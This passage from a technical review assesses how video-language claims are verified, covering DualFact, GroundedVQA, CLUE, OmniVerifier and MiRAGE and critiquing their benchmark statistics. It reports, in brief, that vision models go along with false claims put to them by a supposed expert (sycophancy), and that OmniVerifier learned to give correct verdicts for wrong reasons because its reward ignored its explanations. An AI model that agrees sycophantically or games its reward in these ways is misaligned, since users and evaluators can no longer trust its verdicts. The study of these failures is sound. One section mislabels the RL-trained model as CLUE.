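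0.511 = 0.5995*v* + 0.1719(1 − *v*)

which gives *v* = 0.79. Only about 7% of ingredient errors would then be hallucinations, instead of 16.89%.

This 7% is a rough figure, since the correction assumes that the model's error rates are the same for refuted ingredients as for the test objects. Those rates clearly vary between categories. The model found 74% of refuted crafting objects, more than it could have found at a recall of 60% even if every one had been visible. It found only 2% of refuted cooking locations, although it wrongly "found" 17% of the absent objects in the test. For cooking tools, the correction instead raises the hallucination share from 38% to about 45%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a similar problem when one set of error rates is used for several models, where the corrected comparison can even favour the wrong model.

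Oguz and colleagues ran the same check on facts that the video verifier had refuted. They write that 100% of the errors about actions remained hallucinations, which they interpret as a deeper failure of understanding. But the table for the cooking videos has no row for actions, and the 100% appears under ingredients. If two models both fail to find an ingredient, it may be missing from the clip or chopped too finely for either to recognize.

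### Agreement with people on individual captions

The paper also tests whether people consider captions with higher scores more factual. It reports Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank everything in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Score | Spearman correlation with people |
| --- | --- |
| Text verifier, conceptual facts | 0.429 |
| Text verifier, contextual facts | 0.368 |
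| EMScore, compared with the gold caption | 0.280 |
| Video verifier, conceptual facts | 0.279 |
| Video verifier, contextual facts | 0.222 |
| CIDEr | 0.140 |
| EMScore, compared with the video | 0.019 |
| BERTScore | −0.050 |

CIDEr measures shared wording, while EMScore and BERTScore compare numerical representations of the content. The text verifier did better than all three, but the video verifier only matched the better version of EMScore.

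Oguz and colleagues attribute the video verifier's weaker result to a ceiling effect. Its scores are nearly all high, so they can't rank captions well. If a caption contains three contextual facts and the verifier has a 95.78% chance of supporting each one, independently of the others, about 88% of such captions get a perfect score and tie for first place. At the human acceptance rate, only about 22% would.

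However, the verifier itself causes part of the ceiling. People rejected or set aside about 40% of contextual facts when they had the clip, so the captions did differ in quality. If the verifier accepts 89% of the facts that people didn't mark correct, a real difference of 10 points between two captioners would appear as about 1 point.

The paper leaves unclear whether the human judges scored captions against the gold caption. If they did, both the judges and the text verifier would penalize the same true details for being absent from it. The verifier's higher correlation, 0.429, would then show that it scores captions much as people do, but would be weak evidence that it can identify the captions that are true of the video.

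The sample may be too small to rank the scores reliably. If the roughly 170 conceptual facts came from about 60 captions, each correlation has a margin of error of around 0.25, which is larger than the difference between the two verifiers' correlations.

*VC-Inspector*, the larger of Roy Dipta and colleagues' trained video-based scorers, agreed with human ratings more closely than DualFact's video verifier did. Its Kendall's correlation was 0.426, against 0.232 for DualFact's verifier on conceptual facts and 0.186 on contextual ones. The datasets and human ratings differ, so part of that gap may not be due to the verifiers.

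## GroundedVQA: describing the frame first, then checking the description

DualFact's text verifier agreed with people better than its video verifier did, but it needs a human-written caption for every clip. A vision model can instead describe the frame without seeing the claim, and a text model then checks the claim against this "blind" caption. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, compared this approach with asking the vision model directly, using the same 40 claims for both.

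The claims come from GroundedVQA, Kumar's small system for answering questions about a video. It samples a frame every five seconds, and Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, captions each frame. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the five captions most similar to it. Qwen2.5, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, then uses them to draft an answer as a list of claims, each with the timestamp of the caption it is based on. The system has not yet compared these claims with the frames, although the timestamps make them look checked.

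GroundedVQA then checks each claim as follows:

1. Extract the frame at the cited time from the original video.
2. Have the vision model caption the frame without showing it the claim.
3. Give an NLI model the caption as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.
4. If the label is entailment, mark the claim "grounded" and stop.
5. Otherwise, try the frames five seconds later and five seconds earlier. If no caption entails the claim, mark it "unverified".

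The user sees the verdict next to the frame. Checking a claim took about 0.6 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2.1 seconds to draft an answer.

### Three verifiers on the same claims

Kumar tested the system with 12 questions about *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute animated film. Five questions about things in the film produced 19 claims. Five questions with a false premise, such as one about the colour of a car when the film has no car, produced 14. Two questions about the beginning and end of the film produced 7.

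| Judge | Evidence | Claims flagged as unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | The frame | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, strict prompt | Blind caption | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, lenient prompt | Blind caption | 0 of 40 |
| Small NLI classifier | Blind caption | 12 of 40 |

When Kumar gave the vision model the frame and the claim and asked whether the image supported the claim, it always answered yes. It answered yes even to the claim that the car in the video is blue. As its reason, it repeated the claim word for word.

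The chat model had only the caption, so it could not repeat the vision model's mistake of ignoring the frame. But its verdicts depended entirely on the prompt. When told to answer strictly, it rejected a claim about a squirrel because the caption mentioned a "squirrel character". It accepted every claim, including the fabricated ones, when told to tolerate paraphrase. Liu and colleagues' prompts had also changed how strict Gemini 3.0 Flash was, but prompts moved this much smaller model from one extreme to the other.

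The NLI classifier, a small DeBERTa model trained on standard NLI datasets, accepted the claim that three squirrels are in the forest when the caption mentioned three squirrel characters in a forest setting. It did not accept the claim that rabbits are fighting underwater when the caption described a squirrel and a rabbit on a tree branch.

The comparison slightly favours the classifier. Kumar removed timestamps from the end of claims before running the classifier on them, because captions never contain timestamps. The strict chat model rejected at least one claim over a timestamp, so its claims apparently still included them. Timestamps can't explain all 40 rejections, but the chat model would probably have done somewhat better if they had been removed.

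### Why neutral has to count as unsupported

| Questions | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About things in the film | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| With a false premise | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| About the beginning or end | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 11 claims that the classifier flagged on false-premise questions, it labeled 7 neutral. Captions rarely mention what is absent from a frame. The caption of a forest scene, for example, doesn't say that there is no car, so it doesn't contradict a claim about a blue car. If GroundedVQA had flagged only contradictions, it would have caught 4 of the 14 claims instead of 11.

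The split between neutral and contradiction may depend on the search through neighbouring frames. Kumar's algorithm, as written, gives an unverified claim the result from the last frame tried. A claim that the cited frame contradicts could therefore be labelled neutral because of a frame five seconds away.

Treating neutral as unsupported makes the verifier also reject true details that the caption leaves out, as DualFact's text verifier did. GroundedVQA flagged none of the 19 claims about things in the film, but those claims were less likely than most to trigger this error. The chat model drafted them from captions by the same vision model that wrote the verification captions, so they rarely mention anything that such a caption would omit. Claims from a person or another captioner would probably lead to many more false rejections.

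### The captioner checks itself

The shared vision model can also let false claims pass. Suppose it captions a squirrel as a rabbit, and the chat model then drafts a claim about a rabbit and cites that frame. To verify the claim, the vision model captions the frame again and probably makes the same mistake, so the classifier finds that the caption entails the claim. If the two caption prompts are also identical, which Kumar doesn't specify, the second caption will be almost a copy of the first. The check then mainly tests whether the chat model stuck to the captions it was given. That is useful, since the chat model did invent a car, but it doesn't independently check the claim against the video.

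DualFact had a similar problem because its video verifier and captioner were built on the same model. Describing the frame first keeps the claim from biasing the verifier toward agreement, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the captioner makes every time. Using a different vision model for the second caption would help, at least where the two models don't make the same mistakes.

Kumar reports the type of question each claim came from, but not a human label for each claim. So the 0 of 19 is a false rejection rate of zero only if all 19 claims were true, and any that weren't are false acceptances. On the false-premise questions, Kumar checked the three accepted claims by hand and found them true. For example, when asked who the human character is, the chat model answered that the character is peeking out from behind a rock. The film has no human character, but something was peeking out from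 behind a rock in that frame. The classifier may therefore have caught every false claim in this group, although Kumar doesn't report checking whether all 11 flagged claims were false.

Even if they were, 11 false claims and 19 true ones are too few for a precise estimate. A verifier that accepts 28% of such false claims would reject 11 in a row about once in 40 tries, and one that rejects 18% of true claims would accept 19 in a row about as often. With error rates that high, the factor in front of *p* in the first section's formula would be 0.54 instead of 1. Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

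The paper's summary table is another reason for doubt. It lists flag rates of 0.68 for the NLI classifier and 0.12 for the chat model, but the label counts imply 0.30 for the classifier, and according to the text, the chat model flagged either all claims or none. The label counts are more credible because they match the breakdown by question. If 0.68 came from another run with the same mix of claims, the classifier flagged about 27 claims in that run. Only 21 claims came from the false-premise and beginning-or-end questions, so at least 6 of the flagged claims would have been about things in the film.

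The false claims were also easier to spot than most captioning errors, since a car or a dragon is entirely absent from the film.

Finally, the verifier can't detect when the system has retrieved the wrong frame. When a question is about the beginning of the film, GroundedVQA searches for captions with a similar meaning, and those can come from anywhere in the film. The chat model may then correctly describe a frame from the middle, and the verifier will mark the claim as grounded because the frame supports it, even though the answer is wrong. The verifier accepted 6 of the 7 claims about the beginning or end.

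### Larger models also agree with false claims

Kumar attributes the vision model's 40 acceptances to a leading question, but "Does the image support this claim?" is about as neutral as a request for a verdict can be, so a different wording might not have helped. In Thube (2025), *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, two older models judged whether absurd statements about photos were true or false. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 78% of the statements and Qwen-VL-chat accepted 75%. Replacing "left" with "right" changed LLaVA's answer only 1.2% of the time. Telling the models to answer only from the image, or to reason first, didn't reliably help.

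Thube found much lower rates (8–12%) for contrastive encoders, which score how well a text matches an image. However, these models chose the better match among the candidate statements, while the others had to judge a single statement alone. A false statement is easier to reject when the true one is beside it, so part of the gap comes from the difference between the tests.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) puts explicit pressure on models to agree with false claims. A supposed video expert reports a false observation and asks the model whether it is true. The claims change the order of events, an action, a state or an attribute, such as describing a glass bowl as wooden. *Flattery in Motion* (2025), which defines several kinds of sycophancy for video models, calls giving in to a user's stated belief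 "answer sycophancy".

| Judge | False claims rejected |
| --- | --- |
| People | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 41.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, before instruction tuning | 32.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, after instruction tuning | 25.7% |

The last row shows the model Kumar used, though Kumar ran it in compressed form. It accepted three quarters of the false claims here and all of them in GroundedVQA. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made it more likely to accept claims. The much larger Qwen3-VL still accepted most false claims, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. But the table covers only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

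Models miss false claims even when no expert vouches for them. For *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), people labelled the sentences of model-written captions for 500 videos. Models, including the five that wrote the captions, then watched the videos to find the false sentences. Averaged over captions, Gemini 3 Flash found 37% of the false sentences without sound and 40% with it. GPT-5 mini found 33%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL found 20%. Errors about the order and cause of events were especially hard to find, and the models were unreliable at judging their own captions. The videos last up to 90 minutes, so much of the difficulty may come from finding the right moment, a problem GroundedVQA's timestamps are meant to solve.

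The same benchmark suggests that a caption of the whole video would be poor evidence. On average, 24% of the sentences in Gemini 3 Flash's captions were false, compared with 45% for the worst of the five captioners. Captions of single frames are probably more reliable, because the model doesn't have to follow events.

### What a description loses

A single frame can't show whether a cook is picking up a spoon or putting it down, or which of two events came first. A caption of the whole clip could, but captioning models often describe the usual order of events instead of the one shown. When Sethuraman and colleagues altered videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of changes such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of changes to the timing, such as shuffled frames. In a reversed video of a melting candle, the candle grows, but a model described it as melting. A text verifier that checks claims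 against only that caption would accept the false claim that the candle melts.

A description can also replace other details with the usual ones. In *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, Wang and Chen (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn AI-generated how-to videos into lists of claims. One video about depositing a check with a banking app shows two pictures of the front of the check, but the claim describes them as the front and the back, which is what the real app requires. Another video shows a blood-pressure monitor with the wrong display and buttons, but the claims mention only a monitor, a digital display and a cuff. All the claims from both videos passed the next check, so each video scored 100%.

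A captioner that hasn't seen the claim may also leave out the details needed to check it, such as the colour of a butterfly in a forest. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge that sees the responses from the start, writes down what is in the images, and then checks each claim against those notes. This lets it include the relevant details, but it may describe what was claimed instead of what the images show. Asking the captioner a question about the topic instead ("What colour is the car?") isn't safe either, because a question like that led GroundedVQA's chat model to invent a blue car.

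In return, text is easier to check. A developer can read the caption behind a verdict, and can replace the text verifier without changing the vision model. The verifier also has less input to misinterpret, which Wang and Chen think matters.

### Text alone, or text with a picture

Wang and Chen's comparison tests whether the extracted claims are true of the world. For example, one video implies that setting up cellular service on a Google Pixel 10 involves opening a SIM tray, but that phone model uses software instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each claim from its own knowledge in three ways: from the text alone, with the middle frame of the relevant passage, and with a 2–10 second clip.

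Wang and Chen tested the verdicts against people's choices of the more factually accurate of two videos made for the same request. They counted how often people chose the video with the higher share of correct claims, with half a point for a tie.

| Given to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agreement with people | Claims judged correct, by video generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone | 70.4% | 63–83% |
| Text and frame | 58.3% | 43–62% |
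| Text and clip | 58.3% | 49–70% |

They attribute this to the picture adding objects and actions besides the one in the claim, so that there is more than one thing to check. This is plausible, but the task also differed between the conditions. With text alone, Gemini had to decide only whether the claim was true. With a frame or clip, it also had to decide whether the picture supported the claim, which probably explains much of the drop in claims judged correct.

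The difference in agreement is also uncertain because it rests on 54 pairs of videos. The scores correspond to 38 and 31.5 points, and guessing would earn about 27. The study gives some reason to check a claim's truth separately from its match to the pictures, but it doesn't show that a caption is better evidence than a clip for what happens in the clip.

### Descriptions against pictures with stronger models

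Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence more directly on MiniVer-V, the short-video benchmark from the first section. Claude Sonnet 4 judged claims about 60 of its videos, using either the frames themselves or short descriptions of them that it had written earlier. The transcript and web results were the same in both cases. Macro F1 was 0.585 with descriptions and 0.561 with frames, a difference well within the margin of error.

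The descriptions therefore seem to have lost little, but the test was unlikely to detect a loss. On the full benchmark, a similar version of the system had about the same macro F1 without the frame descriptions and transcript (0.484) as with them (0.469). Most verdicts depended on the web results, so how the judge received the pictures mattered little, and neither version covered motion.

Chen and colleagues also gave Claude's descriptions to GPT-5.5, which reached a macro F1 of 0.586 with all the evidence, compared with 0.518 for Claude. A strong general model can therefore work from another model's captions. This weakens Kumar's expectation that a purpose-built classifier would still beat a prompted model at larger scale. Text benchmarks on which prompted models have caught up with trained verifiers also weaken it.

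*What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) reports a broader comparison from content analysis, where models assign labels to videos instead of checking claims. It covers six open-weight models and 13 labels, such as whether a news video is about a conflict or a sitcom line is sarcastic. In one condition, the model described the video and then chose the label from its own description. This condition was best in 10 of the 78 combinations of model and label, about what would be expected if each of the roughly eight conditions were equally likely to be best. Giving the model the video file was best in 15. For sarcasm, describing first was best for two of the six models.

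What a text version of a video contains matters more for some labels than for others. Sampled frames with sound beat a text version containing only speech and on-screen writing by 0.36 in macro F1 on labels about the visual set-up, such as whether a journalist is visible. The average difference was small for most labels about a story's content.

Giving a model both the extracted text and the frames with sound rarely helped. The median result was no better than with the more accurate input alone, even though each input led to correct answers on some items that the other got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either input produced it would have raised macro F1 by a median of 0.07. Pipal and colleagues needed the human labels to calculate this gain, but a checking system could run the model on each input separately and send disagreements to a person. In Chen and colleagues' test, a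 person would have reviewed 13 of the 60 videos.

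## CLUE: one trained verifier for text, audio and video

A checking system can also flag doubtful claims for human review if its verifier scores how strongly the evidence supports each claim. CLUE (Calibrated Latent Uncertainty Estimation) produces such a score, from 0 to 1, for text, audio and video. Zhang, Martin and colleagues introduced it in April 2026 in *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*.

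Graded scores suit video because footage often supports a claim only partly. Suppose a clip shows flames coming through a cathedral's roof, and the claim is that the fire started in the roof space. The clip makes this likely but doesn't show the fire starting, and a verifier with only two labels can't express that partial support. Scores also let users set their own threshold. *MARQUIS* (Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.5 to filter claims for automatically written articles, but a newsroom might prefer 0.9.

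### What calibration adds

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the evidence supports the claims, so about 80% of the claims it scores 0.8 should be supported. Suppose the evidence supports 80 of 100 claims, and one verifier scores every claim 0.8 while another scores every claim 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, both accept all 100 claims and are 80% accurate, but only the first is calibrated. Mean squared error, the average squared gap between the score and the truth (1 if supported, 0 if not), distinguishes them. It is 0.16 for the calibrated verifier and 0.196 for the overconfident one.

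The calibrated verifier's average score, 0.8, equals the true share of supported claims, whereas counting accepted claims would give a support rate of 100%. Averaging calibrated scores therefore avoids the distortion that the formula in the first section describes, provided the calibration holds for the system under test. But calibration alone isn't enough, because scores of 0.8 for every claim don't show which 20 claims are wrong.

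### Human ratings of news footage

The test claims and footage come from *WikiVideo* (Martin, Kriz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 398 videos about 52 events, ranging from phone footage to television reports. A language model split the opening section of each event's Wikipedia article into atomic claims, and three of the authors corrected them. Annotators then marked whether each video supported each claim through its pictures, its sound or its on-screen text. They agreed much less about pictures (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.446, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about sound (0.780) or on-screen text (0.722). On-screen text was the most common kind of support, so video accuracy on these claims partly measures how well a verifier reads text in the footage.

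Zhang, Martin and colleagues used ten events, including the 2019 Notre-Dame fire and the 2025 Myanmar earthquake. Four expert annotators rated 2,526 video-claim pairs from 0% to 100%. In a pilot study where they rated the same pairs as each other, their agreement (alpha) was 0.71. The annotators could look up background information, such as a map of the Caribbean, but nothing that would settle a claim, such as the path of Hurricane Irma.

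A rating of 0% means the video either contradicts the claim or is unrelated to it. The scale therefore merges contradiction with clear cases of neutral, and its values aren't ordinary probabilities. For example, if the video shows only a flood, the claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails would both be rated 0%, although each has an ordinary probability of 50%.

### How CLUE learns to give a score

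CLUE is based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text, pictures and sound. Zhang, Martin and colleagues fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters, the method also used for DualFact's video verifier. They trained it on text pairs with human probability ratings, the captioned sound recordings in the Clotho dataset, and WikiVideo events outside the test set.

Clotho and WikiVideo have no graded ratings, so two larger "teacher" models supplied them. Qwen3-VL-32B rated the video pairs and Qwen3-Omni-30B rated the audio pairs, both in thinking mode. Each pair's training label is the average of five ratings from its teacher.

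Averaging raised the video teacher's accuracy from 65.7% to 85.7%, though probably on only about 105 pairs, the smallest number that fits the published percentages. The paper also reports that averaging cut the teacher's mean squared error from 0.037 to 0.0000156. The lower figure may compare the average teacher rating with the average human rating over all pairs. It can't be the error on individual pairs, because the teacher's rating was on the wrong side of 0.5 for 14% of them, and an error that small would require nearly all of those ratings to be within about one percentage point of the human ones.

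Zhang, Martin and colleagues then added 100 confidence tokens to the model's vocabulary, each representing a small range of scores. The model assigns a probability to every token instead of writing out a number. The training target is a bell curve (Gaussian) centred on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a label of 0.75, the token at 0.75 gets about 8% of the target probability, those at 0.70 and 0.80 get nearly 5% each, and those below 0.60 or above 0.90 get almost nothing.

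The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target *Q* and the model's distribution *P*:

*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The loss is zero when the two distributions match. If the target curve is centred at 0.75 and the model predicts a curve of the same width centred at 0.80, the loss is 0.5. If the predicted curve is centred at 0.85, the loss is 2, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. A model trained to write "0.75" as ordinary text does not get a lower loss for writing a closer number.

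To produce the final score, CLUE multiplies each token's value by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose it puts 60% on 0.90, 30% on 0.70 and 10% on 0.20. The score is then

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.77

and with a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is "supported". The sum does lose some information. A model torn equally between 0.05 and 0.95 gets a score of 0.50, the same as one that is confident the evidence is half convincing.

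### Accuracy and squared error give different winners

The table shows accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. Only the two versions of CLUE had training for the task.

| Model | Parameters | Clotho | Video | Audio | Video with sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLUE | 3 billion | 95.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| CLUE, writing the number as text | 3 billion | 97.5% | 56.3% | 71.5% | 54.3% |
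| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7 billion | 50.1% | 50.5% | 66.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 74.3% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | – | 22.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | – | 81.1% | – | – |

Qwen3-VL is 6.5 points more accurate than CLUE on video in the paper's own WikiVideo results, which contradicts the paper's claim that CLUE outperforms all baselines on WikiVideo in every modality. The Qwen3-VL family also supplied CLUE's video labels, so CLUE is largely a small model trained to imitate a large one.

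The claim does hold for the graded ratings. These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| Model | Text | Video | Audio | Video with sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLUE | 5.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| CLUE, writing the number as text | 8.1 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 11.4 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 12.6 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7.5 | 10.5 | – | – |

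Taking square roots gives CLUE a typical error of about 28 percentage points on video, compared with 32 for Qwen3-VL. CLUE's scores are therefore closer to the human ratings on average, but a single score is still a rough estimate of the human rating.

### Most of the video claims are probably supported

The 22.1% accuracy needs an explanation, because guessing gives 50% on a yes/no test. A verifier that rejects every claim scores the share of claims that are unsupported, so the balance between the two labels matters, but Zhang, Martin and colleagues don't report it. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) describes a WikiVideo test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Its CLUE scores on video with and without sound match those reported by Zhang, Martin and colleagues. It also reports the 22.1%, but for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

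Other results in the CLUE paper don't fit an even split:

- CLUE's accuracy on video falls steadily as the threshold rises. A threshold of zero accepts everything, so if the fall continues across the whole range, accepting every claim would be at least 74.6% accurate.
- Even the video claims that Qwen3-VL scored lowest had an average human rating of 0.6.
- CLUE's scores were distributed most like the human ratings when its training data had half as many unsupported claims as supported ones.

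If about 78% of the video claims are supported, a model would score 22.1% by rejecting every claim. Accepting every claim would score 78%, which beats CLUE and nearly matches Qwen3-VL. Neither paper reports balanced accuracy, which would correct for this imbalance. On audio, CLUE's accuracy rises with the threshold, which suggests that most of those claims are unsupported. The columns in the accuracy table therefore aren't comparable.

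Qwen2.5-VL did much better when asked for a number than for a yes or no. Human ratings cluster near 0 and 1, according to the paper, so a score on the wrong side of 0.5 has a squared error of roughly 0.25 or more. A model that was wrong on 78% of claims should therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.19 or more, but Qwen2.5-VL's was 0.133. Its 22.1% accuracy probably reflects how it responded to the yes/no prompt, or how the researchers read its answers, more than what it could recognize in the footage.

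### Which parts of the training matter

Zhang, Martin and colleagues changed one part of CLUE at a time.

| Version | Clotho | Video | Audio | Video with sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full CLUE | 95.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| Predicts one number, trained on squared error | 49.8% | 61.0% | 41.1% | 58.5% |
| One teacher rating instead of five | 94.6% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Text, audio and video mixed in each training batch | 95.2% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
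| Evidence removed at test time | 71.6% | 46.5% | 61.0% | 48.1% |

The confidence tokens matter most, but training on all three kinds of evidence also helped. A version trained only on video had a mean squared error of 0.130 on video, compared with 0.078 for the full model, although the full model also had more training data.

The last row tests CLUE on the claims alone, and accuracy drops from 74.6% to 46.5%. Zhang, Martin and colleagues take this as confirmation that CLUE relies on the evidence, and it does show that the video changes many verdicts. But a verifier with no evidence should reject every claim, which would give an accuracy of 22% if 78% of the claims are supported. To reach 46.5%, CLUE must have accepted about 44% of the claims without evidence, assuming it accepted supported and unsupported claims at the same rate.

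The test also can't measure how much the wording of the claims reveals about the correct labels, because the researchers removed the evidence only after training. Training a separate classifier on claims alone, as Gururangan and colleagues did, is a better way to find such clues. The clues still show up on Clotho, where CLUE got 71.6% right without the recordings, so its 95.8% overstates how well it uses sound to check claims.

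### Does sound make the verifier worse?

CLUE's accuracy is 4.5 points lower on video with sound than on video alone. The untrained Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4 also do worse, by 5.3 and 9.7 points. But the two sets contain different claims. Martin, Walden and colleagues say that pictures or on-screen text support the true claims in the video set, while those in the set with sound draw on a combination of modalities, which may make them harder to verify. Isolating the effect of sound would require testing the same claims on the same videos with and without sound.

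The squared errors (7.8 and 7.9) are almost identical, so the drop in accuracy may come from a few more scores falling on the wrong side of 0.5. There could still be a real effect, because Clotho mostly contains everyday sounds, whereas the useful sound in news footage is usually speech. *WikiVideo* also reports worse results with sound on a different task, automatic article writing, where adding transcripts made the articles shorter and lowered their scores.

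The 70.1% may itself be too high. Accuracy on video with sound fell to between 56% and 60% with 10 or 200 confidence tokens, with a target curve width of 0.01 or 0.1, and with each change to the training in the table above. It would be odd for both more and fewer tokens to lower accuracy by over 13 points when the same changes lower it by less than 5 on video alone. More likely, the published model came from an unusually good training run. Repeating the training with different random seeds would test this, but the paper doesn't report such repeats.

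### OmniVerifier: learning from right and wrong verdicts

CLUE learns from a teacher's ratings, so the teacher's mistakes limit how good it can get. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by constructing training examples with known labels. Its model, OmniVerifier-7B, checks whether a still image matches a description and gives a true/false verdict with an explanation instead of a score.

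GPT-5 described complex images using only what was clearly visible. To create false pairs, either GPT-5 changed a detail in the description or an image model painted over an object that the description mentions. Another vision-language model, Seed 1.5-VL, then judged each example ten times, and the roughly 28,000 examples it judged correctly at least six times were kept. This filter removes bad labels but probably also some of the hardest cases.

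CLUE is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, trained further with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a higher reward more likely. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the verdict and one tenth on the format, with no check on the reasoning.

The test, ViVerBench, has 3,594 questions in 16 tasks, and the answer to half of the questions is "true". The table shows accuracy on some of the tasks.

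| Task | Before training | After training | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations | 50.4% | 74.2% | 98.8% |
| Objects | 53.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| Bounding boxes | 67.3% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Mazes | 52.7% | 56.3% | 99.7% |
| Charts | 55.6% | 54.8% | 92.8% |
| Physics in a still scene | 52.9% | 51.7% | 92.9% |
| All 16 tasks | 57.0% | 65.3% | 93.2% |

Training helped most on tasks where the verifier has to match the parts of a description to the parts of an image. Some of the gain on objects may come from the benchmark being built like the training data, since its annotators also made false examples by editing images and descriptions. This similarity can't explain the gain on bounding boxes, which come from existing datasets. Training on objects alone also improved many other tasks, while training on mazes alone improved almost no others.

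The gain is smaller when the model must also explain correctly what is wrong with a false example, with the overall score rising only from 52.3% to 55.9%. On robotics tasks, the share of correct verdicts rose from 67.1% to 72.8%, but the stricter score fell from 62.7% to 42.4%. OmniVerifier had learned to reject more false examples for the wrong reasons, as one might expect when the reward ignores the explanation.

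### When a small trained verifier is worth building

Training helps most when the available general models are weak at the task. On Clotho, Qwen2.5-Omni was no better than guessing, while CLUE was nearly perfect, even allowing for hints in the wording. With the same training, a 5-billion-parameter Gemma 4 beat the untrained 12-billion-parameter version on video, 70.5% to 63.7%. But it did worse on audio, 53.6% to 66.8%, so the training doesn't reliably improve verification for every kind of evidence.

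This kind of lead can disappear within one generation of base models. Qwen3-VL was already out when CLUE appeared, and Martin, Walden and colleagues later tested the newer Qwen3.5 without training it for the task. On the video claims, Qwen3.5 scored 76.3% with 9 billion parameters and 79.6% with 27 billion, compared with CLUE's 74.6%. The smaller model's lead over CLUE is within the margin of error, and the uneven labels make all three scores hard to interpret. On text, the larger model scored 73.3% and CLUE scored 63.9%. OmniVerifier likewise beat GPT-4o (64.5%) on ViVerBench, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already at about 74%.

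These comparisons don't show that training has stopped being useful, because the trained model in each is smaller and older than the untrained ones. Neither project trained Qwen3-VL or Qwen3.5 with its own method, which would be the obvious next test. CLUE's small size also helps when a single report contains dozens of claims and cites several videos, because at the same numerical precision its weights take up about a tenth of the memory of a 32-billion-parameter model's.

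## MiRAGE and MuRGAT: checking citations to video

A claim can be true and still cite the wrong video. Two recent metrics test for this by running a verifier on each atomic claim in a text and the source it cites. MiRAGE, which Martin, Walden and colleagues introduced in October 2025 and revised in 2026, checks citations to whole videos. MuRGAT, published at ICML in 2026, checks citations to a few seconds of video or audio.

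### Four scores for one report

MiRAGE uses a language model to split each sentence of a report into atomic claims. It also needs a reference that has been split the same way, usually a human-written article about the same videos.

Suppose a system writes, "The fire destroyed the spire and most of the roof (video A). Nobody died (video B)." Video A shows the damage, but video B shows only fire engines. In video C, which the system doesn't cite, an official announces that nobody died. The reference contains the same three claims and adds that the bell towers survived.

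| Score | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information precision | Share of the report's claims that the evidence supports | 3 of 3 |
| Information recall | Share of the reference's claims that the report supports | 3 of 4 |
| Citation precision | Share of the report's claims that their cited videos support | 2 of 3 |
| Citation recall | Share of the reference's claims that the report makes in a sentence citing a video that supports them | 2 of 4 |

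MiRAGE then calculates two F1 scores, one for information and one for citations.

Several long videos rarely fit into a verifier at once, so MiRAGE compares a claim with one video at a time and keeps the highest verdict:

citation precision = (1/*n*) Σ max *s*(*c*, *d*)

The sum runs over the report's *n* claims, and the maximum over the videos *d* cited in the sentence containing claim *c*. The verdict *s* is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Information precision uses the same formula but takes the maximum over all the videos on the topic.

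This method can't confirm a claim that needs evidence from two videos together. It also gives the verifier several chances to wrongly accept a claim. If a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims per video, and its errors are independent across videos, it will accept 52% of the claims that none of seven videos supports.

### Checking the video or a written reference

MiRAGE can also check precision without the videos. To check information, the verifier compares each claim with the reference. To check citations, it compares the claim with the reference claims that annotators linked to the cited video. Both comparisons use only text, so they take little compute and avoid the weaknesses of video verifiers.

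As with DualFact's gold captions, true details missing from the reference count as unsupported. Martin, Walden and colleagues accept this for information precision, because a report should stick to what matters. But they consider it a flaw for citation precision, because a citation is correct whenever the cited video supports the claim, even if the detail is minor.

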